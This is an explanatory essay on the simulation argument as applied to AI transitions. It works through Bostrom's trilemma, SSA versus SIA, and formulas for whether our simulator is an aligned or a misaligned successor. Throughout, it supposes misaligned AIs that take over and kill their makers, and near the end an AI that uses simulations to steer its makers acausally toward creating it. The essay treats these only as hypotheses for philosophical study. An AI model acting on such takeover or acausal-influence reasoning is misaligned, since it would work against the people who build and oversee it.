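# If our world is a simulation of an AI transition, what does that say about how AI transitions usually end?

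## What does the simulation argument claim, and what is being asked here?

According to the simulation argument, if civilisations with enormous computing power run many detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, and if the simulated people are conscious, then most people with lives like ours live in simulations, and we probably do too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). Some writers on artificial intelligence have since added that we seem to be living just before, or during, the period in which a civilisation builds machines far more capable than itself, and that a later intelligence might well want to simulate such a period.

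If we live in a simulation of an AI transition, whoever built it probably came out of a period like ours. The builder could be a civilisation whose AI did what its makers wanted, or an AI that departed from its makers' aims. The question is which is more likely, and whether finding ourselves in such a simulation should make us more or less hopeful about how AI transitions usually end.

### Bostrom's three alternatives

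Bostrom does not argue that we live in a simulation. He argues that at least one of the following is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level ever reach technological maturity, the stage at which they have most of the technology that physical law allows. (Bostrom's word for this stage is "posthuman".)
2. Almost no mature civilisations run a significant number of ancestor simulations, his term for simulations of the simulators' own evolutionary history or a variation of it.
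3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation, and so, almost certainly, do we.

The argument works only if simulated people are conscious. Bostrom therefore assumes substrate-independence, the view in philosophy of mind that a mind can run on silicon as well as on neurons if the right computations take place. He needs only a modest version of this view, in which copying a brain's computations down to roughly the level of individual synapses would be enough to produce experience. In the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), 66 respondents gave a median probability of 90% that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle. The sceptics among them doubted that experience accompanies functional organisation at all. "Possible in principle" is a weaker claim than the one Bostrom relies on, so the 90% is better read as an upper bound on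 their support for his assumption.

The argument also requires mature civilisations to have computing power to spare. Barring radically new physics, nobody could simulate a whole universe down to the quantum level, but the simulators only have to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything odd. They can leave out the inside of the Earth, compress the distant galaxies, and fill in what a microscope shows only when someone looks. Most of the computation then goes into simulating brains. Bostrom estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet, built on known design principles, could perform about 10^42 operations per second. Such a machine could simulate a million human histories in seconds. The simulators may also have to model our computers down to the individual logic elements, because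 we check the computers' results. As we build more and faster computers, this could come to take more computation than simulating our brains.

The rest is arithmetic. Let p be the share of human-level civilisations that reach maturity, x the share of mature civilisations that run ancestor simulations, and N the average number that each of those runs. Suppose that H people, on average, live in a civilisation before it matures. Then for every H unsimulated people there are pxN × H simulated ones. H cancels, and the simulated fraction of all people with human-type experiences is

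f = pxN / (pxN + 1)

If one civilisation in a hundred reaches maturity (p = 0.01), one in a hundred of those runs ancestor simulations (x = 0.01), and each of those runs a million (N = 1,000,000), then pxN is 100 and f is 100/101. About 99% of people would live in simulations, even though only one civilisation in ten thousand runs them. For f to fall to a half, pxN would have to fall to 1, so with the same N only one civilisation in a million would run ancestor simulations. N could be far larger, which would make that share even smaller. So f can be small only if p or x is very close to zero, which gives the three alternatives.

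A tiny p need not mean that every civilisation goes extinct early. Civilisations might stall near our level for a very long time, or collapse and never recover. A tiny x requires remarkable agreement among mature civilisations. They might all conclude that it is wrong to create simulated people who suffer, but they would also have to enforce the ban on every member with a big enough computer. Or their members might lose interest. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, an article in the journal *Analysis*, adds fear as a reason. A civilisation that cannot be sure it is unsimulated has to consider that its own simulations may run on someone else's computers, and that whoever controls them may shut it down, either because the computers are overloaded or as a precaution. That fear is reasonable, but it would have to deter nearly every mature civilisation. With p at 0.01 and N at a million, half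 of all people like us would still be simulated if only one in every ten thousand mature civilisations ran simulations.

The 2003 formula ignores differences in population between civilisations. If the civilisations that never simulate anyone had vastly more people before maturity than the ones that do, most people could be unsimulated even with p and x well above zero. *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) identifies this gap and closes it by adding either of two assumptions. The first is that the populations of the two groups before maturity do not differ by an astronomical factor. The second is that people at our particular point in history (close to the dawn of the computer age, say) are not vastly more numerous in the civilisations that never simulate. A later draft, *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, identifies and fixes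 errors in both repaired versions, and describes the result as much less impressive than it first appeared.

### From a fraction to a belief

Bostrom uses what he calls a bland principle of indifference to get from knowing that 99% of people like you live in simulations to being 99% confident that you do. Under this principle, if you know that a fraction f of people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and nothing you know makes your own experiences more likely to belong to one group than the other, then your credence (your degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1) that you live in a simulation should equal f.

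He illustrates this with DNA. Suppose some percentage of the population carries a certain sequence in what used to be called junk DNA, and that the sequence has no noticeable effect. Until you are tested, your credence that you carry it should match that percentage, even though the carriers differ from you and from each other in many ways. He also appeals to betting. If almost everyone lives in a simulation and everyone bets that they do, almost everyone wins.

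People often object that we might be an early generation, living before anybody has built the simulations. Bostrom (2025) agrees in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that we might be, but replies that it also seems to simulated people that they live before the simulations, so if everybody guesses that they are early, nearly everybody guesses wrong.

The principle applies only if you have no evidence about which group you are in. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks we do have some. He thinks that simulation scenarios are less probable than ordinary ones before we look at any evidence, and that our evidence is more likely in an unsimulated world. If he is right about the second claim, the principle doesn't apply to us. The first claim is a weaker objection, because someone who agrees with Bostrom can accept it and still ask which of p and x is supposed to be close to zero.

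The 2003 paper recommended spreading belief roughly evenly over the three alternatives, which gives the simulation hypothesis a probability of about one third. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* attributes an estimate of about 20% to Bostrom in 2005 and one of about 25% to the philosopher David Chalmers in 2022. In the 2025 FAQ, Bostrom commits only to the claim that at least one of the three alternatives is true. He gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a number, partly because a number would suggest more precision than he has.

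### When the number of people is itself uncertain

The bland principle works when you know how many people of each kind there are. Philosophers have two main rules for cases it doesn't cover, in which the hypotheses you are weighing imply different numbers of people. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were a random pick from the observers of your kind who actually exist, a set called your *reference class*. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), you give a hypothesis more weight in proportion to the number of observers in your situation that it implies.

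*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum 2000) works through a thought experiment called God's coin toss, which shows how far apart the two can be. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. On tails he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this, but you have not yet seen the number on your door.

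If you follow SSA, you start with a credence of one half in heads, since the coin is fair and you would find yourself in some room either way. Then you see a 7 on the door. You were certain to get a number no higher than ten on heads, but had a one in a hundred chance of it on tails, so your credence in heads rises to 0.99.

If you follow SIA, your credence in tails is already 0.99 before you look at the door, because tails makes a hundred times as many people. Seeing the low number then favours heads by a hundred to one, which cancels this out, so you end at one half.

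If God had created both groups instead of tossing a coin, everyone would agree that you are probably in the larger group before you see your door, and equally likely to be in either once you see the 7 on it. The dispute is about whether to treat people who might have existed in the same way as people who do.

Olum thinks we should, and he defends SIA with two laboratory versions of the story. In one, the experimenter picks her ten or thousand subjects at random from a very large pool of volunteers, so being picked is strong evidence for tails. In the other, she has promised you a place whichever way the coin lands, so being there is no evidence about the coin. Nearly everyone can agree on both cases, but they disagree about which one resembles coming into existence. Olum says it resembles the random draw, because everybody in the rooms can then reason the same way. At most ten people could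 have a promised place, and if the coin landed tails, the other 990 would have to reason differently.

He also finds a problem with SSA's reference class. Suppose that on tails God makes ten humans and puts chimpanzees in the other 990 rooms. You are a human, and your door has a 7 on it. Under SSA, your credence in heads should be about 0.99 if chimpanzees belong in your reference class, and one half if they do not. It is strange that the answer depends on how you classify chimpanzees when you already know that you are not one. SIA avoids this problem but has another. If a cosmologist had two equally good theories, and one implied a trillion times as many people in her situation, SIA would require her to be almost certain of that one before running any experiments. Neither rule is generally accepted.

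### AI transitions, and three questions about them

Bostrom's formula covers simulations of any stretch of history and includes almost no detail about the simulators. They might be quite unlike us, and Bostrom sees no obvious way to estimate how similar they are, except perhaps by speculating about their motives. To say more, it helps to suppose that they had a particular subject in mind.

*Base reality* is the unsimulated world at the bottom of any chain of simulations. An *AI transition* is the period in which a civilisation builds AI far more capable than itself and settles, by design or by accident, who controls its future. A *transition simulation* is a simulation, with conscious inhabitants, of a civilisation shortly before or during its AI transition. The simulated civilisation need not be the simulators' own, or one that ever existed.

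A transition can leave either of two kinds of successor with the means to run such simulations. An *aligned successor* is the technologically mature civilisation or AI that follows a transition in which the AI pursues what its makers wanted. A *misaligned successor* is an AI that takes control after a transition and pursues goals its makers did not want. Bostrom's p does not distinguish between them, and his first alternative depends a good deal on whether p should count an AI that has replaced its makers. The *alignment base rate*, q, is the share of aligned outcomes among base-reality transitions that leave a successor of either kind. Suppose that of a hundred transitions in base reality, twenty leave nobody, fifty-six leave an aligned successor and twenty-four leave a misaligned one. Then q is 56 out of 80, or 0.7. Nobody knows the real figure. Since the number of simulated people may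 depend on q, the choice between SSA and SIA can affect what we should believe about q.

Three questions are closely related: who runs our simulation, how AI transitions usually end in base reality, and how the transition inside our own world will end.

It is easy to slide between claims about our own future, about civilisations in general, and about who is simulating us. The 2025 forum post *Our Reality* argues that our simulator is a "paperclip maximizer", a stock name for a misaligned AI that turns everything it can reach to some goal its makers would have found worthless. On the post's account, this AI simulates many civilisations like ours to learn what rival superintelligences it may meet as it spreads through space. The post starts by forecasting that we are likely to build such an AI ourselves. It then takes humans to be fairly typical and concludes that civilisations in general often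 build them. From this and the AI's motive for running simulations, it infers that such an AI is simulating us.

Each of those steps could fail while the others hold. One reader objected in the comments that an aligned AI spreading through space would want the same information about its future neighbours, so living in such a simulation gave no reason to revise the odds of alignment. If that is right, the motive for running the simulation doesn't indicate which kind of AI is running it. Most successors in base reality could also be aligned but run so few transition simulations that the rare misaligned ones create most simulated people. And an aligned successor might simulate transitions that go wrong in order to study them, so well-meaning simulators would not guarantee a good ending for us.

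Inferring our own prospects from those of civilisations in general needs care. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, an early draft of his paper, Bostrom (2001) set our risk of extinction equal to the share of civilisations at our stage that go extinct, but only if we have no evidence that ours is special. News of an approaching meteor would be such evidence. Being in a simulation might be too, since simulators choose where to start a history and what to put in it, and they may have had reasons to pick an unusual one. They can also choose when to stop. In the published version, Bostrom says that simulating even one mature civilisation might take too much computing power, and that if so we should expect the simulators to end the run just as we are about to become one. The transition in our world would then have no outcome, whatever the value of q.

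## Would anyone be left to run simulations if AI transitions usually end badly?

Bostrom's first alternative is that almost no civilisation at our level reaches technological maturity. People who expect AI to destroy humanity often think this alternative is true. They reason that if civilisations like ours usually build AI that destroys them, nobody is left to run simulations, so we are probably not in one.

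The AI could still run simulations, even if its makers were dead. An AI that can seize and keep control of a civilisation's future already has most of the technology a simulator needs, or soon will.

### What the first alternative counts

The usual wording makes this mistake easy to make. In his FAQ, Bostrom states the first alternative as a claim about the human species, which is "very likely to go extinct" before it reaches the posthuman stage. In *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* he also defines that stage in terms of humankind, by the technology it has acquired. Read literally, the first alternative is true if an AI kills everyone, because humankind never reaches that stage.

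The number of simulated people, though, depends on how many mature successors exist and how many simulations each one runs, whether or not those successors are human. If you count every AI takeover as a failure to reach maturity, p falls towards zero, but the formula then leaves out the simulations that the AIs run. At least one of the three alternatives would still be true, but the first and the third could now both be true, so accepting the first would no longer be a reason to reject the third.

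Other writers' versions differ on this point. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) lists five propositions that together entail that you are probably in a simulation, and one of them is that many advanced civilisations do not destroy themselves. A civilisation killed by an AI it built has surely destroyed itself, but it has also produced a possible simulator. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019), Turchin, Batin and colleagues state the first alternative as our going extinct before anyone creates a powerful AI capable of detailed simulations. An AI takeover makes this version false, because by then the AI exists.

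The example in Bostrom's 2001 draft fits the first alternative under either wording. He thought the most natural interpretation of that alternative was extinction through some powerful new technology, such as self-replicating nanobots, mechanical bacteria that feed on dirt and organic matter. These nanobots could kill everything on the planet and would not go on to run simulations. If we consider only whether humans survive, this outcome is the same as an AI takeover.

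### Three endings

Of all the civilisations in base reality that get as far as ours has, some will leave an aligned successor, some a misaligned one, and some no successor. The last group includes civilisations that never finish building advanced AI because a war or a pandemic stops them.

| Ending | Do the makers survive? | Is a possible simulator left? |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned successor | Yes, or they become something they wanted to become | Yes |
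| Misaligned successor | Possibly not | Yes |
| No successor, through extinction | No | No |
| No successor, through permanent collapse | Yes | No |

The simulation argument depends on whether anything remains that can build and run very large computers, even if it isn't the species that made the AI. A nuclear war that leaves scattered farmers and no industry spares the species but leaves nobody able to run simulations, while an AI takeover could wipe out the species and leave an AI that can run them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a related distinction between the collapse of civilisation and human extinction. A process that wrecks the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill every survivor, and extinction could also come without a separate stage of collapse.

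Some AI disasters would leave no successor to run simulations. A fairly limited AI might help somebody design a pathogen that kills everyone, or an AI might kill its makers before it could keep the power stations running, and shut down a few weeks later. These disasters belong with wars and pandemics. A forecaster who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 50% therefore hasn't told us much about whether a successor would be left to run simulations. If 45 of those 50 percentage points are for takeover by a lasting AI, only five are for an ending without a successor.

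With the endings separated, the three alternatives become:

1. Almost all civilisations at our stage leave no successor of either kind.
2. The successors that do exist, aligned and misaligned together, run very few transition simulations on average.
3. Almost everyone who lives around the time of an AI transition lives in a simulation.

The formula changes to match. Let a be the share of these base-reality civilisations that leave an aligned successor and m the share that leave a misaligned one. An aligned successor runs r_A transition simulations on average, and a misaligned one runs r_M. For each base-reality civilisation at our stage there are then, on average,

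S = a × r_A + m × r_M

transition simulations. If each contains about as many people as the period it simulates, and if we ignore simulations run inside other simulations, the simulated share of everyone who lives around an AI transition is

f = S / (S + 1)

Suppose that out of a million civilisations at our stage, one leaves an aligned successor and the other 999,999 fail. Suppose also that every successor, aligned or not, runs a thousand transition simulations. If AI takeover causes all the failures, there are a billion simulated civilisations and a million unsimulated ones, so f is 99.9%. If nuclear war causes them instead, the original civilisations do just as badly, but only the one aligned successor is left to run simulations. There are then only a thousand simulated civilisations, and f is about 0.1%.

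The example assumes that misaligned AIs run simulations. If r_M were zero, f would be 0.1% in the takeover case too. We would then be unlikely to live in a simulation, but the reason would be that misaligned AIs choose not to run them, which falls under the second alternative, rather than that they killed their makers.

### Does our own extinction matter?

Our survival matters even less than this suggests. If we are in a simulation, the simulators are outside our world, so our extinction cannot stop them from having built it. Turchin and colleagues use this to widen the argument, concluding that either we live in a simulation, or civilisations, AIs and other processes that create simulations are absent or extremely rare throughout the universe. Their possible simulators include an AI hostile to its makers.

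They allow that human extinction could affect the number of simulations in one indirect way. If our extinction were inevitable, its cause would have to be very general, and since we are presumably typical, it would threaten civilisations elsewhere too. That seems right, but whether it makes simulations rarer depends on the cause. If civilisations everywhere blow themselves up, few simulators are left, but if their own AIs displace them, there are about as many possible simulators as there would be if every civilisation had succeeded.

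### From superintelligence to simulation, and back to doom

In *Singularity and inevitable doom* (2012), the philosopher Jesse Prinz had already argued that the likelihood of superintelligence makes it likely that we are simulated. He was commenting on an article in which David Chalmers argued that human-level AI would lead, probably within centuries, to AI as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond mice. Chalmers added the proviso "absent defeaters", meaning catastrophes, resource shortages, or a decision not to build such systems.

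In his reply to the 26 commentaries on *The Singularity*, Chalmers sets out Prinz's reasoning. If an explosion of machine intelligence is likely, one has probably happened already. Simulated beings will then greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated, and our creators are superintelligent. Prinz predicts that our creators will destroy us before we build anything able to threaten them, which would be a "defeater" in Chalmers's terms.

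Chalmers has some sympathy with the simulation argument but doubts its last step. He expects the great majority of simulations to run unobserved. Superintelligent beings might start millions at once, leave them running, and collect the statistics at the end. If they took precautions against anything leaking out, the simulations would pose little danger to them, and they would not need to shut one down in self-defence.

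This answers a worry about safety well, but a simulator who didn't fear us might still end the run to save computing power, as Bostrom suggested. Turchin and colleagues expect that to happen soon after the simulated civilisation builds superintelligent AI, because the new AI would start running its own simulations.

Prinz's argument requires the creators to be superintelligent, whether or not they do what their own makers wanted. The doom he predicts would also happen to us, inside the simulation. If he were right, most civilisations that approach superintelligence might never reach it, because most of them are simulated and someone switches them off. Nearly all AI transitions in base reality could still be going well. In *On singularities and simulations* (2012), from the same symposium, Barry Dainton also considers AIs the likely creators of simulated lives. He says that future AIs might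 create such lives for entertainment or scientific experiments, if no ethical scruples prevent them.

### Could AI risk still make simulation less likely?

The astronomer Milan Cirkovic argues in *Linking simulation argument to the AI risk* (2015) that, under a range of plausible scenarios, the link between simulations and AI makes it less likely on balance that we live in a simulation. He points out that Bostrom formulated the simulation argument without reference to the AI technologies that simulations would depend on, or to the dangers of those technologies. He concludes that we should give higher priority to "traditional" risks such as misused biotechnology, nuclear winter and supervolcanoes.

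The three endings would disprove the link if it were only that simulators need advanced AI and advanced AI tends to kill its makers. The traditional risks on Cirkovic's list do bear on the first alternative, since none of them leaves a successor. A better argument for his conclusion uses the second alternative.

In the 2001 draft, Bostrom argued that in a world without ancestor simulations, mature societies could contain practically no wealthy, independent individuals with human-like desires and the freedom to act on them, because sooner or later one of them would simulate some history for fun. He thought this a demanding condition, and for societies descended from ours it is. But a civilisation would meet it if a single misaligned AI controlled all its resources, and if that AI had no use for simulations, there would be none. So the more often AI transitions end in takeover, the less surprising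 it would be if hardly anyone ran simulations.

I think this is the most that can be saved of the idea that AI risk counts against our being simulated.

This argument has limited force, because misaligned AIs from different civilisations would presumably have very different goals, and nearly all of them would have to abstain from running simulations. In the example with a million civilisations, suppose that each misaligned AI that runs simulations simulates a thousand transitions. If about one in a thousand misaligned AIs did this, half of all people in our position would be simulated.

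A commenter on the forum post *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* expects any AI, whatever its goals, to find it useful to run millions of simulations of civilisations close to building AI, in order to estimate how common other civilisations are and what their AIs want. A sceptic could reply that an AI might be curious about these questions without using much computing power on them. But if Bostrom's estimates of computing power are right, even a small share of an AI's computing power would be enough to run many simulations. The sceptic would have to argue that AIs wouldn't investigate these questions at all, or that they could answer them without creating anyone conscious.

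### What counts as evidence for the first alternative

Bostrom thinks we can get evidence about the three alternatives by watching how our own civilisation fares. In the FAQ, he says that if we found hazards on the way to maturity that destroy practically every civilisation, the first alternative would become more probable and the other two less so. The reverse would be true if we came close to maturity "with no clear peril in sight".

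Our situation matches neither case very well. We may be getting close to maturity, but many people see a clear peril in the technology that would take us there. What we should infer depends on which bad ending that technology might bring.

Suppose you start with a credence of one third in each of the rewritten alternatives, treating them as exclusive for simplicity. You then learn that half of all base-reality civilisations at our stage end in takeover by a lasting, misaligned AI. This rules out the first alternative, because at least half of these civilisations leave a successor. If the news doesn't favour either of the other two, your credence in each rises to one half. Learning that AI is more dangerous than you had thought has then made you more confident that you live in a simulation. But if you also think that takeovers make the second alternative more plausible, it should receive more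 of the credence you had in the first, and the simulation hypothesis may gain little.

If you had learned instead that all but one in a billion civilisations at our stage die in nuclear wars, you should have moved nearly all your credence to the first alternative, unless you thought the rare survivors each run billions of simulations.

Nobody has evidence of this kind about other civilisations. We have the record of only one, which may itself be simulated, and it is a weak guide even to the first alternative. Getting close to superintelligent AI shows that earlier hazards did not stop us, but we can infer little from it about a hazard that arises at the last step, such as an AI just capable enough to kill everyone but not capable enough to survive afterwards.

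### The least that follows from being simulated

If we live in a simulation, somebody or something built the computer that runs it. The builder could conceivably have matured without going through an AI transition, but Bostrom expects simulators to rely on superintelligent AI to fill in the details of a simulated world efficiently and convincingly, so a builder without such AI would be unusual. The builder may also be simulated, but the chain of simulations ends in base reality, where a successor's machines do all the computing.

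So at least one civilisation's AI transition in base reality left a successor with the means to simulate people and some reason to do it. Such successors need not be common, because a single one with enough computers could account for every simulated person, even if a million other civilisations left nothing behind. An AI that had killed its makers could have built our world as easily as one that had served them.

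## How would one work out which kind of successor is running the simulation?

If you knew how often each kind of successor arises, and how many transition simulations each kind runs, you could count simulations to find the chance that our simulator is aligned. Suppose a hundred AI transitions in base reality left a successor, and q is 0.1, so ten successors are aligned and ninety are misaligned. If each runs one transition simulation, aligned successors run ten of the hundred simulated civilisations. Someone who lives in one of those hundred, with no idea which, should think there is a 10% chance that her simulator is aligned.

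If each aligned successor runs ten simulations while each misaligned one still runs one, aligned successors run 100 simulations in total and misaligned ones run 90. The chance that an aligned successor is running our simulation then rises to 100 out of 190, or about 53%, even though alignment still fails nine times out of ten.

### The odds formula

In general, out of n successors, q × n are aligned and run r_A transition simulations each on average, while (1 - q) × n are misaligned and run r_M each. Dividing one total by the other cancels n and leaves

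odds that our simulator is aligned = [q / (1 - q)] × [r_A / r_M]

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so odds of 1 to 9 are a probability of 10%. The term q / (1 - q) is the number of aligned successors in base reality for every misaligned one. The term r_A / r_M is the average number of transition simulations run by an aligned successor, divided by the average number run by a misaligned one. Civilisations that left no successor do not appear because they run no simulations.

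The averages include successors that never simulate anyone. If 999 out of a thousand misaligned AIs run no simulations and the other one runs a million, r_M is a thousand.

Here are four cases, each with a hundred successors:

| q | Simulations per aligned successor | Simulations per misaligned successor | Total run by aligned successors | Total run by misaligned successors | Chance that our simulator is aligned |
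|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 900 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

The chance that our simulator is aligned equals q only when aligned and misaligned AIs run simulations at the same rate. Suppose q is 0.9, but each misaligned AI runs a hundred times as many simulations as each aligned one. Then nine in ten AI transitions go well, yet misaligned AIs run more than nine in ten of the simulated civilisations. We could therefore be fairly sure that our simulator is misaligned even if alignment usually succeeds. If aligned AIs ran far more simulations instead, we could be fairly sure that our simulator is aligned even if alignment usually fails.

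The simulator is more likely to be aligned than misaligned when r_A / r_M is greater than (1 - q) / q. If q is 0.1, the average aligned successor has to run more than nine times as many simulations as the average misaligned one, and if q is 0.01, more than 99 times as many. If q is 0.7, the average aligned successor can run less than half as many, and aligned successors will still account for most simulated civilisations.

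### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that we are in a transition simulation and that base reality is large enough to contain many successors of both kinds. Both groups of simulated people then exist, as when God fills both sets of rooms in Olum's story, so the dispute between SSA and SIA does not arise. It does arise if you are unsure of q and want to know whether being simulated should change your estimate of it.

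It also treats every simulation as having the same number of conscious people. Brian Tomasik's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) describes "solipsish" simulations, which contain only a few people in a small area for a short time. He borrows an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone in the future attends a simulated party set at the turn of the millennium. The computer simulates the people in the building and perhaps a few outside the window. If the guest wanders off into the city, the computer may erase the partygoers and create people in the streets.

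Suppose nine in ten simulations run by aligned successors were parties of this sort, and every other simulation, whoever ran it, contained a whole planet's population. The parties would add almost nobody to the total, so where the chance of an aligned simulator was 53%, it would fall back to about 10%. To allow for such differences, r_A and r_M should count simulated people rather than simulations.

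The formula also doesn't use any information about what our world is like. Suppose some feature of our world appears in half of the simulations run by misaligned AIs but in only a tenth of those run by aligned successors. Noticing that feature should divide the odds of an aligned simulator by five.

The formula covers only simulators in base reality. If our simulator is itself simulated, the chance that it is aligned depends on how simulated transitions end, and the people outside can influence that by choosing what to simulate.

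### Counting resources instead of successors

A successor's simulation rate depends on what it owns, how much of that it spends on simulations, and what each simulation costs:

simulation rate = resources held × share spent on transition simulations / cost of one simulation

Tomasik's article on whether altruists should focus on the near term or the far future contains a similar model. He multiplies the number of civilisations about to colonise space by the average computing capacity each will have, and by the fraction of that capacity used to simulate civilisations at the same stage. He measures capacity in years of human-equivalent experience, so the unit already accounts for the computing power a simulation needs.

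He finds the fraction very hard to estimate. It might be close to 100% or below 10^-15, and he uses 10^-6 for his calculation. He assumes that one part in ten thousand of all capacity goes to ancestor simulations of some kind, and that one in a hundred of those covers the period just before a civilisation spreads into space. He thinks one part in ten thousand is probably too high as a typical figure, but he wants an average over possibilities, and a 0.05% chance that mature civilisations use 20% of their capacity this way would be enough to produce that average.

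Even tiny shares can pay for a lot of simulations. Bostrom cites estimates of between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second for a human brain. At the top of that range, simulating eight billion brains for thirty years takes a little under 10^36 operations. The planet-mass computer in Bostrom's estimate performs about 3 × 10^49 operations in a year. If it spent a millionth of them on transition simulations, it could run about thirty million a year. At a share of 10^-15 it would manage about one every thirty years, but a successor with a thousand such computers and a million years to spare would still get through some thirty million. (This applies Tomasik's fractions to raw operations, which is rough, since some computations may involve far more experience than others.)

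Putting resources into the odds formula makes the number of successors much less important. Multiply the number of aligned successors by what each holds on average, and you have the total resources in aligned hands. The odds become

[total resources of aligned successors / total resources of misaligned successors] × [share spent by aligned / share spent by misaligned] × [cost per simulation for misaligned / cost per simulation for aligned]

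where each share is a share of the group's total. Suppose that nine aligned successors settle one galaxy each and a single misaligned AI takes a thousand. Then q is 0.9, but aligned successors hold only nine galaxies out of 1,009. If everyone spends the same share and pays the same price, the chance that our simulator is aligned is about 0.9%.

*Our Reality* argues that the simulator is misaligned partly because such an AI could control thousands of galaxies' resources. But an aligned successor could control as many, so this makes a misaligned simulator more likely only if misaligned AIs tend to have more resources.

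Uncontrolled AIs might get a head start. As the post points out, an AI that begins expanding earlier will occupy more space, and a civilisation that rushes may well finish its AI sooner and be more likely to lose control of it. The advantage looks small, though, because if expansion goes on for billions of years, a civilisation that spends an extra century making its AI safe gives up very little territory.

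Restraint could make a much bigger difference. An aligned successor whose makers were content with a few star systems, or wanted to leave most of the universe alone, would control far fewer resources than an AI that wanted to use every star. But the makers might not be so modest, and some misaligned AIs may have goals that a single planet can satisfy.

Using less computing power per simulation doesn't always let an AI simulate more conscious people. *Our Reality* predicts that the AI would save computing power by faking most of the cosmos and most of human history, and by making many apparent people non-conscious. Faking the stars leaves more computing power for simulating people, so the AI can create more of them. Replacing half the population with non-conscious characters may halve the computing power each simulation needs, but it also halves the number of conscious people in it, so the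 total the AI can create stays about the same. One reader of the post pointed out that engineers don't simulate cars and aircraft molecule by molecule. He suggested that an AI that only wants to know roughly what kind of AI humans would build might manage with a simplified model that has nobody conscious in it. Because we are conscious, we couldn't be in any of those models, however many the AI ran.

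Estimates of q may therefore matter less than one would expect. Raising q from 1% to 99%, which is about as far as opinions on alignment could reasonably differ, multiplies the odds of an aligned simulator by roughly ten thousand, but Tomasik's range for the share spent on simulations covers a factor of 10^15. Some of that uncertainty cancels, because the two kinds of successor's shares affect the odds only through their ratio. For example, if simulations of this period are useless to everybody, both shares will be low. How much uncertainty remains depends on whether aligned and misaligned successors want such simulations for different reasons.

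### What the purpose of a simulation would tell us

Tamsin Leake, co-founder and head of research at the AI alignment organisation Orthogonal, starts from the purposes that a simulation of our time might serve. In a forum post under the name carado, she describes four such purposes and asks what each would imply about the parent universe, the world that contains the computer running the simulation.

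The simulation might be a game. People living after superintelligence might want to experience the most important century in history, perhaps by taking part with their memories removed. Leake thinks this would be good evidence that the future outside the simulation is at least somewhat aligned, since it would contain agents who find our world interesting. But the suffering in our world bothers her. The players may have found some way to make it acceptable, or suffering on an enormous scale may be a real danger in the parent universe.

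Her worry is compatible with an aligned successor, because an AI that faithfully served a few callous people would count as aligned, and those people might enjoy a realistic game with billions of unwilling extras. If our world were such a game, that would therefore be much better evidence that the makers kept control than that they were kind.

The simulator might also want to predict rival superintelligences, which is the motive *Our Reality* gives its simulator. Leake adds a more exotic version, in which the simulator has met a superintelligence that runs in encrypted form and replays how that superintelligence came to exist in order to find its key or starting state. She thinks we can infer little about the parent universe from this purpose, since both kinds of successor would have a use for prediction.

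The simulation could also be part of an indirect alignment scheme, in which a civilisation builds a superintelligence that does not yet have the right goals but contains a process meant to find them. Simulating our world might be a step in that process. Leake calls this a pretty good sign, because the makers would have managed to start the process, though they would still have to hope that it made good use of us.

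A commenter on *alignment work in anomalous worlds*, a later post by Leake, thinks that a simulation of our situation is probably for research, and that the simulators may need the alignment problem solved themselves. He was answering people who hope that simulators would save us if we failed at alignment, and he asks why they would run a simulation in which we have to solve it. If the simulators do need a solution, their own AI transition isn't over, and they are neither aligned nor misaligned successors. The odds formula has no term for simulators like these, who could simulate billions of people but wouldn't yet have settled what their AI will do with the future.

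The remaining purpose is for an AI to make its own creation more likely, which it might try to do by running many altered simulations of people building superintelligence. The AI cannot act on its makers in the past. But according to an idea from decision theory, people who reason alike will tend to make the same choices, whether they live in the original world or in a copy of it. By deciding which copies to run, and with what changes, the AI might therefore affect what such people tend to do, including the ones who built it. Philosophers call this influence acausal because no signal passes between the two worlds.

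Leake doesn't think this purpose would show whether alignment had succeeded. If the reasoning is sound, AIs with all sorts of goals would probably act on it. If it is mistaken, an AI that acts on it may have got the mistake from its makers, which would be weak evidence that they had at least some influence over how it makes decisions. The evidence is weak because training can leave an AI with habits that nobody intended.

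| Purpose of the simulation | Leake's verdict on the parent universe | Effect on r_A / r_M, if the verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| A game | At least somewhat aligned, though possibly at risk of vast suffering | Raises it |
| Predicting other superintelligences | Says little, since both kinds would want to do it | None |
| Part of an indirect alignment scheme | A good sign, since the makers got the process started | Unclear, since the transition may not be over |
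| Making the AI's own creation likelier | No particular sign of success or failure | None, or very little |

To see how purposes affect the odds, suppose that q is 0.1 and that every successor, aligned or not, runs ten simulations to predict its rivals, while each aligned successor runs ninety more as games. Then r_A is 100, r_M is 10, and the chance that our simulator is aligned is 53%, as in the earlier case with a ratio of ten to one. That chance would rise to 100% if we learned that our world was a game, and fall back to 10% if we learned that it was a prediction.

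A simulation's predictive purpose is neutral evidence about which kind of successor runs it only if both kinds run predictive simulations on the same scale. An aligned successor might want to know about its rivals just as much but refuse to create billions of people who suffer to learn about them. If it ran a tenth as many predictive simulations as a misaligned AI did, and q were 0.1, the chance that a predictive simulation had an aligned simulator would be about 1%.

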